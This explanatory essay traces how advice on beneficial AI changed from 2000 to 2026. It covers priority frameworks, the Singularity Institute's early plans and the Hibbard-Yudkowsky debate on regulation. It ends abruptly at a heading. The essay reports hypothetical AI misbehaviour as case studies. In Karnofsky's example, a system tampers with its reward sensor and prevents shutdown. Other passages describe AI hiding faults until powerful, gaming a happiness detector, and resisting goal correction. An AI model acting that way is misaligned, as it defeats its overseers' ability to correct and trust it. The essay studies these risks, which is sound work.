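# What people and organisations were advised to do for beneficial AI, and how the priorities changed, 2000 to 2026

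## Who gave the advice and how they ranked actions

Since 2000 a loose group of researchers, charities and funders has published advice on how to make advanced artificial intelligence turn out well for humanity. They have asked donors to give money, students to devote their careers to the problem, AI researchers to pay attention to safety, and governments to make rules. In the 2020s some of them asked AI companies to slow down or stop. The advice changed a good deal, sometimes because the advisers had changed their minds about AI and sometimes because circumstances had changed and the same reasoning led to different advice.

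Much of the advice concerns systems more capable than any that existed when it was written. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2016 essay for the funder Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky expected progress in AI to do more good than harm, through better medical diagnosis, fewer traffic accidents and faster science. He also thought AI could lead to a global catastrophe in two ways. Terrorists or authoritarian rulers might use it to develop an enormously powerful technology, or a capable system might cause an accident by pursuing a goal its designers had specified badly.

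His example of an accident starts with a system that learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. In a video game, the reward is the score, and the system learns to play well. A more capable system with access to the wider world could instead tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, then keep people from switching it off. Tests might never reveal the problem, because the system would behave this way only once it had enough skill and access to do so.

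In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) had given a starker example, in which people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. A conventional world war, however terrible, falls outside this definition because humanity could recover from it. He ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among ways to sudden extinction, in rough order of probability, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which humanity might be living.

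Two fields developed in response to these worries. Technical safety research is scientific and engineering work on making AI systems do what people intend, and alignment is its central part. AI governance is research and practical work on the laws, institutions and agreements that steer AI development. Karnofsky wanted more of both. He thought results in one could change the case for the other, since attention could shift to misuse if researchers found promising ways to prevent accidents.

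Five organisations come up often. The Singularity Institute, a nonprofit founded in 2000 and renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on keeping the goals of a self-improving AI good for humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), now closed, was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied large questions about humanity's future. 80,000 Hours gives career advice to people who want to do a lot of good with their work. It described Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, as a foundation with billions of dollars committed. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that funds research on AI risk and organises open letters.

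### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

None of these groups could pay for everything. In *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, the Future of Life Institute gave the plain reason for ranking: there was too little money, and there were too few researchers, to avoid trade-offs. The ranking method that spread most widely came from Karnofsky, who devised it around 2013 at the project that became Open Philanthropy. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a mathematician at FHI, turned it into a formula in late 2014, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework*, a reference entry on the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do the most good with limited resources. The formula is a product:

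good done per extra dollar = importance × tractability × neglectedness

- Importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- Tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- Neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

Multiplying the three factors cancels the percentages and gives the good done per extra dollar, or per extra year of someone's labour. Tractability is the least intuitive factor, and 80,000 Hours came to express it as the share of a problem that doubling the resources spent on it would solve. In *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems*, the organisation suggested that a doubling might remove 10 to 100% of the damage where progress is easy, but only another 1% where it is slow.

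Suppose two problems are equally important and tractable. Solving 1% of either is worth 1,000 units of good, and each 1% added to a field's resources solves 0.1% of its problem. The first field spends $10 million a year and the second spends $1 billion. A donor with a million dollars can add 10% to the small field, which solves 1% of its problem and yields 1,000 units. The same million adds 0.1% to the large field, which solves 0.01% of its problem and yields 10 units, a hundredth as much.

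If the small field grows from spending $10 million to spending $1 billion, the next million achieves a hundredth of what it used to, even though the problem matters as much as before. Advice to give money to a field can therefore be sound in one decade and poor in the next. In the scoring system from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, every two points stand for a factor of ten, so this growth would lower the field's neglectedness score from 8 to 4. 80,000 Hours treats a gap of four points in the total score as enough for reasonable confidence that one problem is the better choice, so growth alone could erase a lead of that size.

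The formula is correct as arithmetic because the units cancel. The empirical assumption is that a 1% increase in resources produces roughly as much progress in a large field as in a small one. That holds if benefits rise with the logarithm of resources, because the value of the next dollar is then inversely proportional to the total already spent. (With a true logarithm, the donor's advantage in the example is about 95 times, because a 10% increase is large enough to have diminishing returns itself.) Cotton-Barratt defended this assumption in a post on what he called the law of logarithmic returns. He argued that people tend to take the cheapest and most promising opportunities first, so each later step costs more. His example was new drugs in the United States, where approvals have come at a roughly steady rate while research spending has grown exponentially, though he granted that other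 causes might contribute.

He also said that returns may be higher than the law predicts at the very start of a field and lower near the end. He cited a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, which found that the number of first-rate contributors to young fields grew with the square root of the total number of contributors. If progress followed that pattern, a hundredfold growth in resources would cut the value of the next dollar only tenfold. The formula does not work for a field with no resources, because any first dollar is an infinite percentage increase. The field of AI risk was tiny for most of the 2000s, so the formula is least reliable for the earliest advice. William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder later replaced neglectedness with a more general factor, leverage, which also covers problems where returns stay constant or increase.

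The example also assumed that importance and tractability stayed fixed while the field grew. But growth can bring better-defined problems and trained staff, which raise tractability, or it may come with news that makes the danger look greater. Low spending is a good sign only when others neglect a problem for bad reasons. 80,000 Hours gives ageing as a doubtful case, since one reason few people work on its causes is that many scientists think the problem is very hard to solve. *Against neglectedness* argued that 80,000 Hours' definitions give neglectedness too much weight in any case.

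Importance depends heavily on values. 80,000 Hours gives special weight to future generations, and in its table it gives reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1% the same score as curing cancer. It calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today could accept every estimate about AI and still rank the problem much lower. The total scores imply that some problems are 10,000 times better to work on than others, but 80,000 Hours does not believe the real differences are so large.

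The best problem to work on can also depend on who would be working on it. In *Best problems to work on?*, Anders Sandberg, a researcher at FHI, ranked AI third among threats to humanity's future, after nuclear war and biotechnology. He added that it might come first for a group like FHI, which could do something about the neglect of AI while people worked out how much priority it deserved.

### Differential technological development

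Bostrom's 2002 paper offered a different way to choose between actions, based on the order in which technologies arrive. He began by arguing that if a technology has large commercial potential and needs no rare materials or huge factories, some country or company will probably develop it even if others agree to ban it. A ban that is sometimes broken is good enough for many harmful technologies, but not for a self-replicating machine, because a single breach could destroy the biosphere.

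Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast technologies are developed and in what order. Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that protect against the dangers posed by other technologies. In biotechnology, this would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. In nanotechnology, defences should be in place before many independent powers can attack.

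Applying the principle to AI, Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting and wanted it early, in contrast to the later calls for a pause. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that a superintelligence could advise on policy and help to build defences against nanotechnology, whereas nanotechnology, if it came first, would do little to make superintelligence safer. The main exception he allowed was that it might be better to reach superintelligence by copying human minds into computers, which nanotechnology would make much easier.

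Whether the principle favours slowing AI down therefore depends on how dangerous AI is compared with the other threats it might remove. A later paper, *Differential technological development*, used survey estimates of various catastrophes to calculate that faster AI could easily lower the total risk of the most extreme ones. It cautioned that the result was very sensitive to numbers that are hard to estimate, and that other values would reverse it. A narrower use of the principle, speeding up safety research relative to the rest of AI research, avoids much of this difficulty because it makes sense whether AI arrives early or late. The AI company Anthropic made this a goal in *Core views on AI safety* (2023).

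### Timelines, difficulty and audience

Advice can also change with beliefs about timelines, which are estimates of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, examined this in 2014 in *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. Because a distant threat is hard to see clearly, someone who spends a decade on it may later find that she chose the wrong risk, the wrong part of it, or work that mainstream researchers would have done anyway. Ord thought it plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while an hour spent recruiting others could be worth ten times as much as an ordinary hour. In a then-recent survey of experts, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040. With decades left, he expected the best career advice to move from building the movement,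 to gathering flexible resources such as money and influence, to specialist technical work.

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) gave a reason to do more of the technical work now. If AI comes early, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each person's work matters more. He compared work aimed at AI within 20 years with work aimed at AI 20 to 70 years away, and asked colleagues at FHI for estimates. By their median answers, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but work on the early case was 1.5 times as well targeted, and the late case would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying these figures made extra work on the early case about 3.3 times as valuable. In a second model, where work done now attracts more work later, work on the late case was about 1.5 times as valuable. The individual estimates varied enough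 to reverse either result, and Cotton-Barratt concluded only that early arrival might deserve more attention than it was getting.

Ord (2026) argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody yet has enough evidence to pin down when AGI will arrive, and that people should plan their collective work with that uncertainty in mind. In July of that year he told Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

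Two people with the same timelines and values could recommend a research grant or a ban, depending on how hard they thought it was to make AI safe. Anthropic set out three cases in 2023. If existing methods are already nearly enough, the main work left is on misuse, lost jobs and shifts of power between countries. If the problem is hard but solvable, the priority is a large scientific effort. If nobody can control a system much more intelligent than its makers, nobody should build one, and safety researchers can help most by proving the danger and raising the alarm.

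Finally, advisers consider who will listen. In 2016 Karnofsky worried that publicity about AI risk would bring premature regulation and turn AI researchers against the subject, so he wanted to stay close to those researchers and avoid alarm. In 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, described a similar restraint in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He wrote that safety advocates, including his company, had concentrated on transparency laws, limits on chip exports and the collection of data about jobs because little else had seemed possible. He now asked for mandatory testing of the most powerful models by outside parties and for a government power to block their release. He said he was asking for more because the evidence of danger was clearer and policymakers were more open. Both changes came within months of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each influenced him.

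## The Singularity Institute's first plans, 2000 to 2003

The Singularity Institute grew out of a plan to build superintelligence as fast as possible. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1999) described how programmers and donors could help create an intelligence greater than any human's, an event he called the Singularity. He kept revising the plan through 2000.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence quickly because he thought nanotechnology, the building of machines at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superintelligence in place first to prevent this. He planned to start with a seed AI, a program less intelligent than a person that could redesign itself repeatedly, becoming more intelligent and better at redesigning itself each time. His target was 2010, and preferably 2005. He presented these dates as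 deadlines for building superintelligence before nanotechnology, not as forecasts, and allowed that both technologies might progress more slowly. Neither a superintelligence nor a nanotechnological war had arrived by the end of 2010, so his main reason for haste was wrong, at least on that timescale.

He thought a mind would need an enormous amount of original programming, not just a few simple principles and a lot of hardware, and that no single project could pay for all the work. He therefore proposed an open-source core called Aicore, which volunteers would improve as they had improved the Linux operating system. Companies would build an industry around it, starting with tools that helped programmers write and debug software. By his figures, information technology took up half of all capital spending in the United States, so a substantial saving would attract businesses. Their investment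 would improve the tools, and a program that understood source code would be a step towards one that could rewrite its own.

A nonprofit would pay for the first prototype, rent supercomputers for the final stage and let supporters make tax-deductible donations. Yudkowsky expected it to start with foundation grants and one or two full-time developers, then grow to a couple of dozen people. In the long run he hoped for money from Silicon Valley millionaires. He did not count on small donors, because even organisations that seek small gifts typically get 80% of their funding from a few large ones.

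His outreach plan had the same narrow focus. It would give Internet tycoons and programmers, especially open-source programmers, the whole case for the Singularity, and give science fiction fans and readers of *Wired* a version that invited them to feel part of it. His concern with politicians, television reporters, religious fundamentalists and truck drivers who had lost their jobs was how they would react. He wrote that the easiest path would have no interference from politicians and no television programmes on the subject. He doubted that this could last, because the idea was powerful enough that someone else would spread it.

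Yudkowsky told his readers to oppose any attempt to regulate AI and to evade the rules if they passed. He thought a complete and enforceable ban was unlikely in the United States unless the Singularity became a major public issue, and expected limits on government funding or rules on disclosure instead. Even so, he advised keeping copies of all materials in several countries and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a full ban came, he thought the programmers might have to work in secret and exchange encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program across the Internet, mainly because it would have been a tempting target for regulators and protesters.

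Within months, Yudkowsky called much of this plan obsolete, in a note he added after the Institute's founding in July 2000. He wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary, that the Institute no longer intended to work in the open, and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. He now thought a seed AI would take fewer resources than he had supposed, but he kept the old strategy as a fallback in case he was wrong. He did not announce any change in his views on the race with nanotechnology or on regulation.

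### The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*

By the middle of 2001 Yudkowsky was writing mainly about what such an AI would do once it existed. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits people and does not harm them, even after it has improved itself far beyond human intelligence. Most of the book is about how to design such a system. In the sixth chapter he compared three policies, putting minus signs beside regulation and relinquishment and a plus sign beside what he called selective support.

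Yudkowsky began by arguing that someone who finds every existential risk equally unacceptable may prefer a small chance of avoiding all risk to accepting a moderate risk. In his example, one option carries a 20% risk of disaster. The other has a 5% chance of avoiding the danger altogether and a 95% chance of leading to a 90% risk, which makes the overall risk 85.5%. He thought campaigns against AI appealed to people for this reason. Like Bostrom, he also wanted AI to come before nanotechnology.

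Yudkowsky argued against delay because computing power was growing. In March 2001 a single chip performed around a billion operations per second, and that figure was doubling every couple of years. More computing power makes AI easier to build, because trial and error can replace some of the builders' insight. It does not obviously help with making the AI Friendly, which depends on design and understanding. As computing power grows, people who could not make an AI Friendly become able to build one anyway. With enough computing power, any good hacker could build an AI, or one might come about by accident. Yudkowsky concluded that Friendly AI should arrive soon after AI first became feasible.

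He did not expect safety to slow a careful project much. He estimated that even a project racing for the Singularity would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. That estimate depended on his own theory of Friendliness, which nobody had tested on a working system. He added that if funding came to matter much more than researchers' intelligence, safety would depend on how widely AI developers accepted a workable theory.

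#### Regulation

Yudkowsky opposed regulation partly because he expected the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would also be the most likely to solve the problem of Friendliness. He thought a committee, or Congress, would enforce whatever theory its members found most plausible. Every proposal he had heard for a mandatory feature was for something "unbreakable" or "nonremovable", like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws forbidding robots to harm people. He thought such proposals treated the AI as a prisoner looking for a way out. He expected legislators who thought this way to see an AI's ability to revise its goals as a loophole and forbid it, although he considered that ability essential for correcting the programmers' mistakes.

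He did not think a review board of experts would solve this problem. The board could help only if at least one of the leading projects was less competent than its members, and it would also impose its ideas on every project more competent than the board. He also argued that official backing for one theory, even his own, would replace open argument with political influence and slow the search for a better theory.

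Yudkowsky did not believe anyone could write a law that would guarantee a Friendly AI and also let a court verify compliance objectively. Some safety rules are fairly easy to inspect. For example, the Foresight Institute's guidelines on nanotechnology recommended that self-replicating devices encrypt their blueprints, so that a copying error would scramble them. Yudkowsky compared Friendliness instead to modular code, which programmers write as separate, self-contained parts. A law can force a programmer who does not understand modularity to write code that looks modular, but it cannot make the code good. He preferred informal pressure from people able to judge how well a project was doing.

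That last argument sets a very high standard. Laws on cars and medicines don't guarantee safety either, and a rule can be worth having if it stops some of the worst projects. Yudkowsky's stronger point was that a bad rule could do harm by forcing capable developers to use a design that fails.

#### Relinquishment

In an April 2000 *Wired* article, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy proposed relinquishment, or deciding not to develop a technology at all, for AI and nanotechnology. Yudkowsky objected to Joy's constant use of "we". He wrote that a humanity united enough to give up AI could more easily end world hunger or make every nation a liberal democracy. As a test, he suggested first persuading the whole world to give up nuclear weapons, which have few or no civilian uses.

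Like Bostrom, he thought a ban that some people evaded could be good enough for some technologies, such as human cloning, but he expected a failed ban on AI to be worse than none. Even if the United States and most other countries outlawed AI research, growing computing power would put AI within reach of countries outside the ban, then smaller groups, and finally individuals. The projects that obeyed the law would probably have been the more careful ones. A ban would also stop researchers from sharing what they knew about Friendliness and would hide the remaining projects from the public. Even a campaign that changed no laws could spread the idea that AI is evil and make it harder to interest developers in Friendly AI.

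#### Selective support

Yudkowsky proposed instead to choose which technology should arrive first and speed up its development. This is close to Bostrom's differential technological development, but without slowing dangerous technologies. Its practical advantage was that partial success was still useful. The first researcher or donor who supports Friendly AI already moves it forward a little, whereas a campaign for a law may achieve nothing until it has enough votes. He named the Institute as an example of the strategy and invited readers to support it or start their own efforts.

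The argument holds if the supported work makes AI safer. An early donor to the Institute was also betting on a particular theory of Friendliness, and work based on a mistaken theory could speed up AI without making it more Friendly.

### What the Guidelines asked of developers

The Institute published its recommendations to AI projects separately, as the *SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (SIAI stood for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence). They covered the design of the AI itself, including features that projects might soon need for later, more capable versions to be Friendly.

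In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky recommended that an AI treat its current top-level goal as a hypothesis about what is Friendly. If the goal were correct by definition, any change would conflict with it, so the AI would have a reason to resist. An AI that regards its goal as possibly mistaken can accept a correction. Alex_Altair, in a summary of the same title for the Alignment Forum's wiki, writes that this feature becomes necessary once an AI can resist changes to its goal.

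The fifth recommendation was that the AI should model the process that created it and judge which influences on that process were valid, with the programmers' help where necessary. For example, if a programmer's unconscious prejudice had entered the source code, the AI should notice and remove it.

The book also proposed limiting how much the AI could improve itself between checks by its programmers. The AI would count its improvements since the last check. After 50,000, it would call the programmers and regard further improvement as slightly undesirable. If it still reached 51,000, it would stop and wait. Yudkowsky warned that any such slowdown would have to be short, so that a less careful project did not overtake this one.

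Developers were free to ignore all of this. In that respect the Guidelines resembled the safety policies that AI companies later wrote for themselves.

### Hibbard's case for a regulator

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought the voluntary approach was a fundamental mistake. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), he argued that the researchers' good intentions would matter little because the most dangerous AIs would run on $5 billion computers owned by corporations and governments, not on a researcher's $5,000 desktop. Corporations would give their AIs the goal of making profits, and governments would give theirs political and military goals.

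Hibbard accepted that the key ideas might come from individuals who wanted to benefit everyone, but he thought wealthy organisations would still obtain them, since researchers publish their work, sell it or do it for an employer. A government might also seize the research, as the United States had done with cryptography research in the 1970s. He concluded that only a strong public movement, acting through elected government, could force these organisations to build AI that served everyone. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce rules, much as governments restrain companies that make dangerous cars or pollute rivers.

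He also objected to the wording of the Guidelines. He could find no rigorous definition, there or in the book, of key terms such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken". A company could interpret such words to suit itself.

Yudkowsky (2003) replied the next day in a mailing-list message that kept Hibbard's subject line, *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He granted that the theory was incomplete and that a finished one would have to describe Friendliness entirely in terms of things an AI can observe or compute. He added that the Guidelines could not force anything on unwilling programmers, and he saw no chance that anyone could enforce Friendliness on a developer who opposed it.

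He disagreed completely about ownership. Few people want to destroy the world, he wrote, and the danger was that someone would do it by accident. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could just as well give it values that fairly represented humanity. If its maker lacked that knowledge, the AI would not pursue what the maker intended, whatever that was. A company that tried to build a superintelligence for profit would therefore cause a catastrophe and gain no advantage. He agreed that the largest computers were the most dangerous, but his reason was that they let people build AI without understanding it.

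Yudkowsky then listed six assumptions that he thought Hibbard's politics required, and rejected them all. They included the assumptions that AIs are tools which amplify their users' goals, that all developers improve at roughly the same rate, and that government workers can inspect a design and tell whether it is safe. He conceded that the dispute might be ordinary politics if powerful organisations merely owned influential programs that could not rapidly improve themselves, but he was worried about AI that could.

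Hibbard answered that he had never said safe AI would be easy or denied that AIs would evolve. He pointed out that governments already inspected the design and operation of nuclear plants, and that Americans had decided through democratic politics to stop building new ones. He did not expect regulating AI to be simple, but he was sure that AI without democratic control would be unsafe.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who joined the discussion, thought much of the disagreement was about how fast AI would improve. Rules and careful review may help if AI improves gradually, but may come too late if one program suddenly transforms itself. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away and the Singularity to follow years or decades later. He thought regulating AI research in 2003 was counterproductive and wanted regulation to begin once machines showed real intelligence, when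 he expected frightened voters to demand it.

Hibbard agreed with Yudkowsky that Joy's prohibition was impossible, but he did not accept that rules would hand the lead to outlaws. An illegal project would have to hide its computers, staff and network connections, while a government could put far more money into a safe project. He noted that the American federal budget was about $2.3 trillion and imagined an effort like the Manhattan Project.

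### An attempt at an enforceable rule

Yudkowsky challenged him to name one regulation, detailed enough to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe outcome. He said that nobody who favoured regulation had ever met this challenge. This test was fairer than his 2001 demand for a guarantee.

Hibbard drafted a regulation for AI, though he warned that he had no experience of regulation or law enforcement. It covered any machine that learned and could perform at least a set number of mathematical operations per second, perhaps 10^15. The machine's only initial goal would have to be human happiness. Experts in human behaviour would train a separate program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and the AI would learn to produce more of what that program recognised.

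In the strict version, only a government project could build such machines. Hibbard wanted to control chips, because factories that make them are much easier to find than the chips themselves. Every chip above a certain power would detect when it was part of a large cluster working on one problem, and would shut down unless the cluster had an inspection certificate. Another possibility was to sell the most powerful chips only to inspected computing centres. Police would cultivate informers, and treaties would provide for inspectors like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. A milder version allowed licensed private projects, but government inspectors would work within the design teams and the designers would bear the burden of proof.

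Yudkowsky criticised the goal but not the chip controls. He argued that an AI rewarded for signs of happiness could drug everyone, or make quintillions of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. It would pass its tests because the fault would stay hidden until the AI was powerful enough to replace people. Hibbard replied that an intelligent machine would learn what long-term happiness involves, including family, freedom and useful work. He wrote that he enjoyed hearing happiness in his wife's voice and never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

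The reply does not answer the objection. Hibbard cares about his wife as well as the sound of her voice, but his rule gave the AI only the sounds and expressions to care about. A more intelligent system would understand the difference between a happy person and a mannequin, but that would not make it prefer the person. Yudkowsky later used the proposal as an example in a book chapter on AI risk. In *Two draft papers* (2006), he explained that other AI researchers had made similar mistakes and that he had picked Hibbard's because Hibbard had published it.

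Yudkowsky thought the episode also showed the problem with trusting Congress, which he believed could not understand how little it knew. Hibbard saw this view as contempt for ordinary people and compared it to the contempt of the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s. He wrote that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute.

### How the premises have fared

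Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, found it hard to imagine the Institute beating Google, IBM, Microsoft or the American and Japanese governments. He was right about who would build the most capable systems. In 2026 a few very rich companies lead the field, with computing centres that cost billions of dollars, and the Institute never built its seed AI. He has so far been wrong to expect the American government to take over any small group that built such a system first. He cited the case of George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who tried to patent an encryption device in 1977, after which the government ordered him to keep his work secret.

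The way these companies build AI undermines Yudkowsky's trust in the brightest researchers. They train large models on huge amounts of data and cannot fully explain how those models work. These methods depend far more on hardware than he expected when he wrote *The Plan to Singularity*, and look more like the brute force he later feared. Talent still matters, but a company can lead the field without solving the problem of Friendliness. He reasoned in 2001 that safety would then depend on how widely developers accept a workable theory, and developers have yet to agree that any theory would work for a superintelligence.

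Yudkowsky's fear that legislators would write the wrong goals into law has not come true. AI laws mostly require companies to test their systems, document them and disclose problems. Officials can check whether companies have done this, but compliance does not prove that a system is safe, so his point about verification stands. Detailed rules can also become outdated. Hibbard's draft set a threshold meant for machines at around human intelligence, but it would now cover individual high-end AI chips, which perform about 10^15 simple operations per second. Hibbard's idea of controlling AI through the supply of chips has held up better, and the United States restricts exports of the most powerful ones.

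Hibbard also expected that once machines surprised people with their intelligence, politicians would not allow unregulated AI, just as they did not allow unregulated nuclear power. This was too confident, since Amodei was still asking for mandatory outside testing in 2026, after capable systems had been in public use for several years.

No major country has banned advanced AI, so the claim that a ban would put less careful groups in the lead is untested. The leading systems currently cost so much to build that a lone hacker is unlikely to build advanced AI first, which weakens one step of Yudkowsky's argument. That could change if computing becomes cheaper. MIRI itself later called for an international halt to advanced AI development.

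The disagreement over ownership also remains unresolved for superintelligence. Companies today influence how their models behave through training, and their choices affect users, as Hibbard would have predicted. But Yudkowsky had already excluded such systems from his argument, treating them as a matter of ordinary politics. He claimed that an AI able to improve itself rapidly would escape the intentions of all its builders, including a company that wanted only profit.

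## The action lists of 2010 to 2012

By 2010 the Singularity Institute described its work as research, education and conferences, and people there had begun listing what others could do about AI risk. The earliest list was for scientists. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that the Institute was too small to do all the necessary research itself, and that they hoped to start research programmes that others would carry on.

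### Work whose benefits compound

They expected that learning how to reduce the risk would become easier as advanced AI came closer. Until then, they recommended actions whose benefits would compound. For example, a paper on AI risk may persuade a graduate student to enter the field, and she may then write more papers and recruit others. Ord later made a similar argument for building the movement first.

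They did not recommend the global restrictions that Bill Joy had suggested. A superintelligence with the right goals could help cure diseases and prevent nuclear war. They thought the hope of such benefits, together with the competitive advantages of AI, would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce.

Their main proposal was research on Friendly AI, in which theoretical computer scientists would look for designs for a system that could rewrite itself and still keep the same goals. They thought it might be possible to guarantee what a system would try to do, though not that it would succeed. For example, a programmer inspecting the chess program Deep Blue could not prove that it would beat Garry Kasparov, but could see that it searched for winning positions. A system can try another tactic if one fails, but it may not recover from a bad change to its own code, and it might have to make a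 million changes in a row.

They expected most goals to survive this process. They wrote that Gandhi would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. Choosing the right goals at the start was the hard part, because human values are complicated and change over time. An AI with the moral code of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. They suggested that an AI could learn its values from people and do what those people would ask for if they knew more and thought faster.

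This programme worked best if programmers could find an AI's goals in its code, as they could with Deep Blue but cannot with today's large trained models. The mathematics may still clarify what a stable goal is, but nobody can apply it directly to those models.

Yudkowsky and his colleagues also proposed research on brain emulation, which means copying the workings of a particular person's brain into a computer. Emulating someone with known motives might be a safer route to advanced AI. Neuroscientists would study whether this was possible, evolutionary theorists would look for ways to prevent dangerous competition among emulations, and social scientists would work on the laws emulations would need.

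Another programme was to model the risks of AI, and the speed at which it might improve, with tools from game theory, economics and computer security. Good models would help scientists, students and funders choose what to work on. The remaining programme was to improve the institutions that would have to respond, through better forecasting, better ways of combining expert opinions, and international cooperation. One worry was an arms race won by whoever was most willing to give up safety for speed.

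They did not rank the four programmes or estimate how quickly the benefits of each would compound. Almost any research could pass such a loose test, because research usually leads to more research, including research that makes AI more powerful. They asked readers for cost-benefit analyses and invited co-authors and visiting researchers, but did not ask for money.

### Donors and researchers

In 2011, Luke Muehlhauser, who became the Institute's executive director that year, wrote a guide for people who wanted to save the world. He advised most of them to donate to an organisation working on the technical problems, such as the Institute or FHI. He wrote that a banker who gave money away could do more good than a charity worker or a researcher. 80,000 Hours promoted this idea as "earning to give".

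Capable researchers could work on the problems themselves, and most of the guide listed these under the headings of safe designs, safe goals and strategy. He repeated several of them in *The AI Problem, with Solutions*, a chapter of an online book for general readers. In one problem, an AI needs to establish that a proposed change to how it makes decisions will be an improvement, but Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, limits what a formal system can prove about its own reliability. Another problem arises when an AI adopts a better model of the world that doesn't contain the things its goal refers to, so the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

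In the same chapter, Muehlhauser described a race between safety research and research that made AI more capable, with the capability researchers ahead and widening their lead. He asked general readers to donate and to persuade others to take safety seriously, especially AI researchers, philanthropists, clever young people and people with influence.

Muehlhauser thought most of the work on safe designs would bring both Friendly and unfriendly AI closer. He still wanted people to do it because he believed nobody could build Friendly AI without it.

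He also admitted that he did not know whether researchers should prioritise controlling AI or strategy, or whether the field should prioritise research or growth. He asked, for example, whether people would make more progress over ten years by starting research at once, or by first spending seven years raising money and teaching people to reason better, and then hiring more and better researchers.

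If all researchers are equally productive, ten people who start now do 100 years of work in a decade. A group that starts after seven years has only three years left, so it needs 34 people to do more. Waiting would therefore produce more research only if the number of researchers more than tripled in the meantime, and it would have to grow even more if early research also attracted recruits. Such growth was quite possible in a field this small.

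So Muehlhauser was asking people to give money before he could tell them what it should be spent on. This can be reasonable, because an organisation can save some of the money until it knows more, but donors then have to trust its judgement. In 2012 Karnofsky argued publicly that the Institute did not deserve their support.

### Meta-work, strategy work and direct work

People often asked Muehlhauser what they should do, and he gave a fuller answer in *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?* (2012). He wrote it for readers who already considered AI the most pressing existential risk. He gave two reasons for that view. Safe AI could reduce the other risks, but work on those risks would not make AI safe. AI might also plausibly arrive before them.

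He divided the possible work into three kinds:

- Meta-work = building up money, skills and a community, which will be useful whatever the right approach turns out to be.
- Strategy work = studying the problem to find out which actions would help.
- Direct work = taking those actions, for example through technical research, politics or the development of a particular technology.

Meta-work included choosing a career that paid well, starting a local group, improving humanity's forecasting through prediction markets, and improving oneself. The example given for self-improvement was Vladimir Nesov, who had spent most of the previous few years learning mathematics before turning to research full-time.

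Muehlhauser advised people who did mostly meta-work to also give a small sum, such as $15 a month, to strategy or direct work. Experience around the Institute suggested that people who did only meta-work for a while might never do anything else. When a reader proposed a to-do list as a cheaper reminder, he replied that the problem was habit, since someone who puts off direct work day after day may find it hard to start.

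Strategy work meant answering questions such as whether AGI would be safer if it came sooner or later, and how to prevent an arms race. People had discussed many of these questions in blog posts and on mailing lists, often in their own vocabulary, and busy academics could not be expected to read a thousand messages. Volunteers could find sources, and researchers could write up the existing arguments clearly or produce new ones.

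Muehlhauser put strategy before direct work because most researchers were unsure which direct actions would help. People disagreed about whether some of these actions would reduce or increase the risk. Suppose an action is equally likely to do 10 units of good or 10 units of harm, so its average effect is zero. If a study can show which it will be, people can act only when the action helps. They then gain 5 units on average, or 4 after subtracting 1 unit for the effort of the study. That effort is wasted if the study cannot settle the question, and questions about technology that does not yet exist are hard to settle.

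One reader pointed out that some altruists might pay for a campaign to ban AGI while others invested in AGI companies to speed up its development, both to reduce the risk. Muehlhauser agreed. He recalled that in 2004 he and a friend had spent hours going to vote for opposing presidential candidates, when they could have stayed at home and given money to something they both supported. He added that investing in an AGI company could also push it towards safety, and that he knew at least three people who seemed to be doing this.

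#### The nine kinds of direct work

Muehlhauser listed nine kinds of direct work that people had proposed. He put "Or not?" after four of them.

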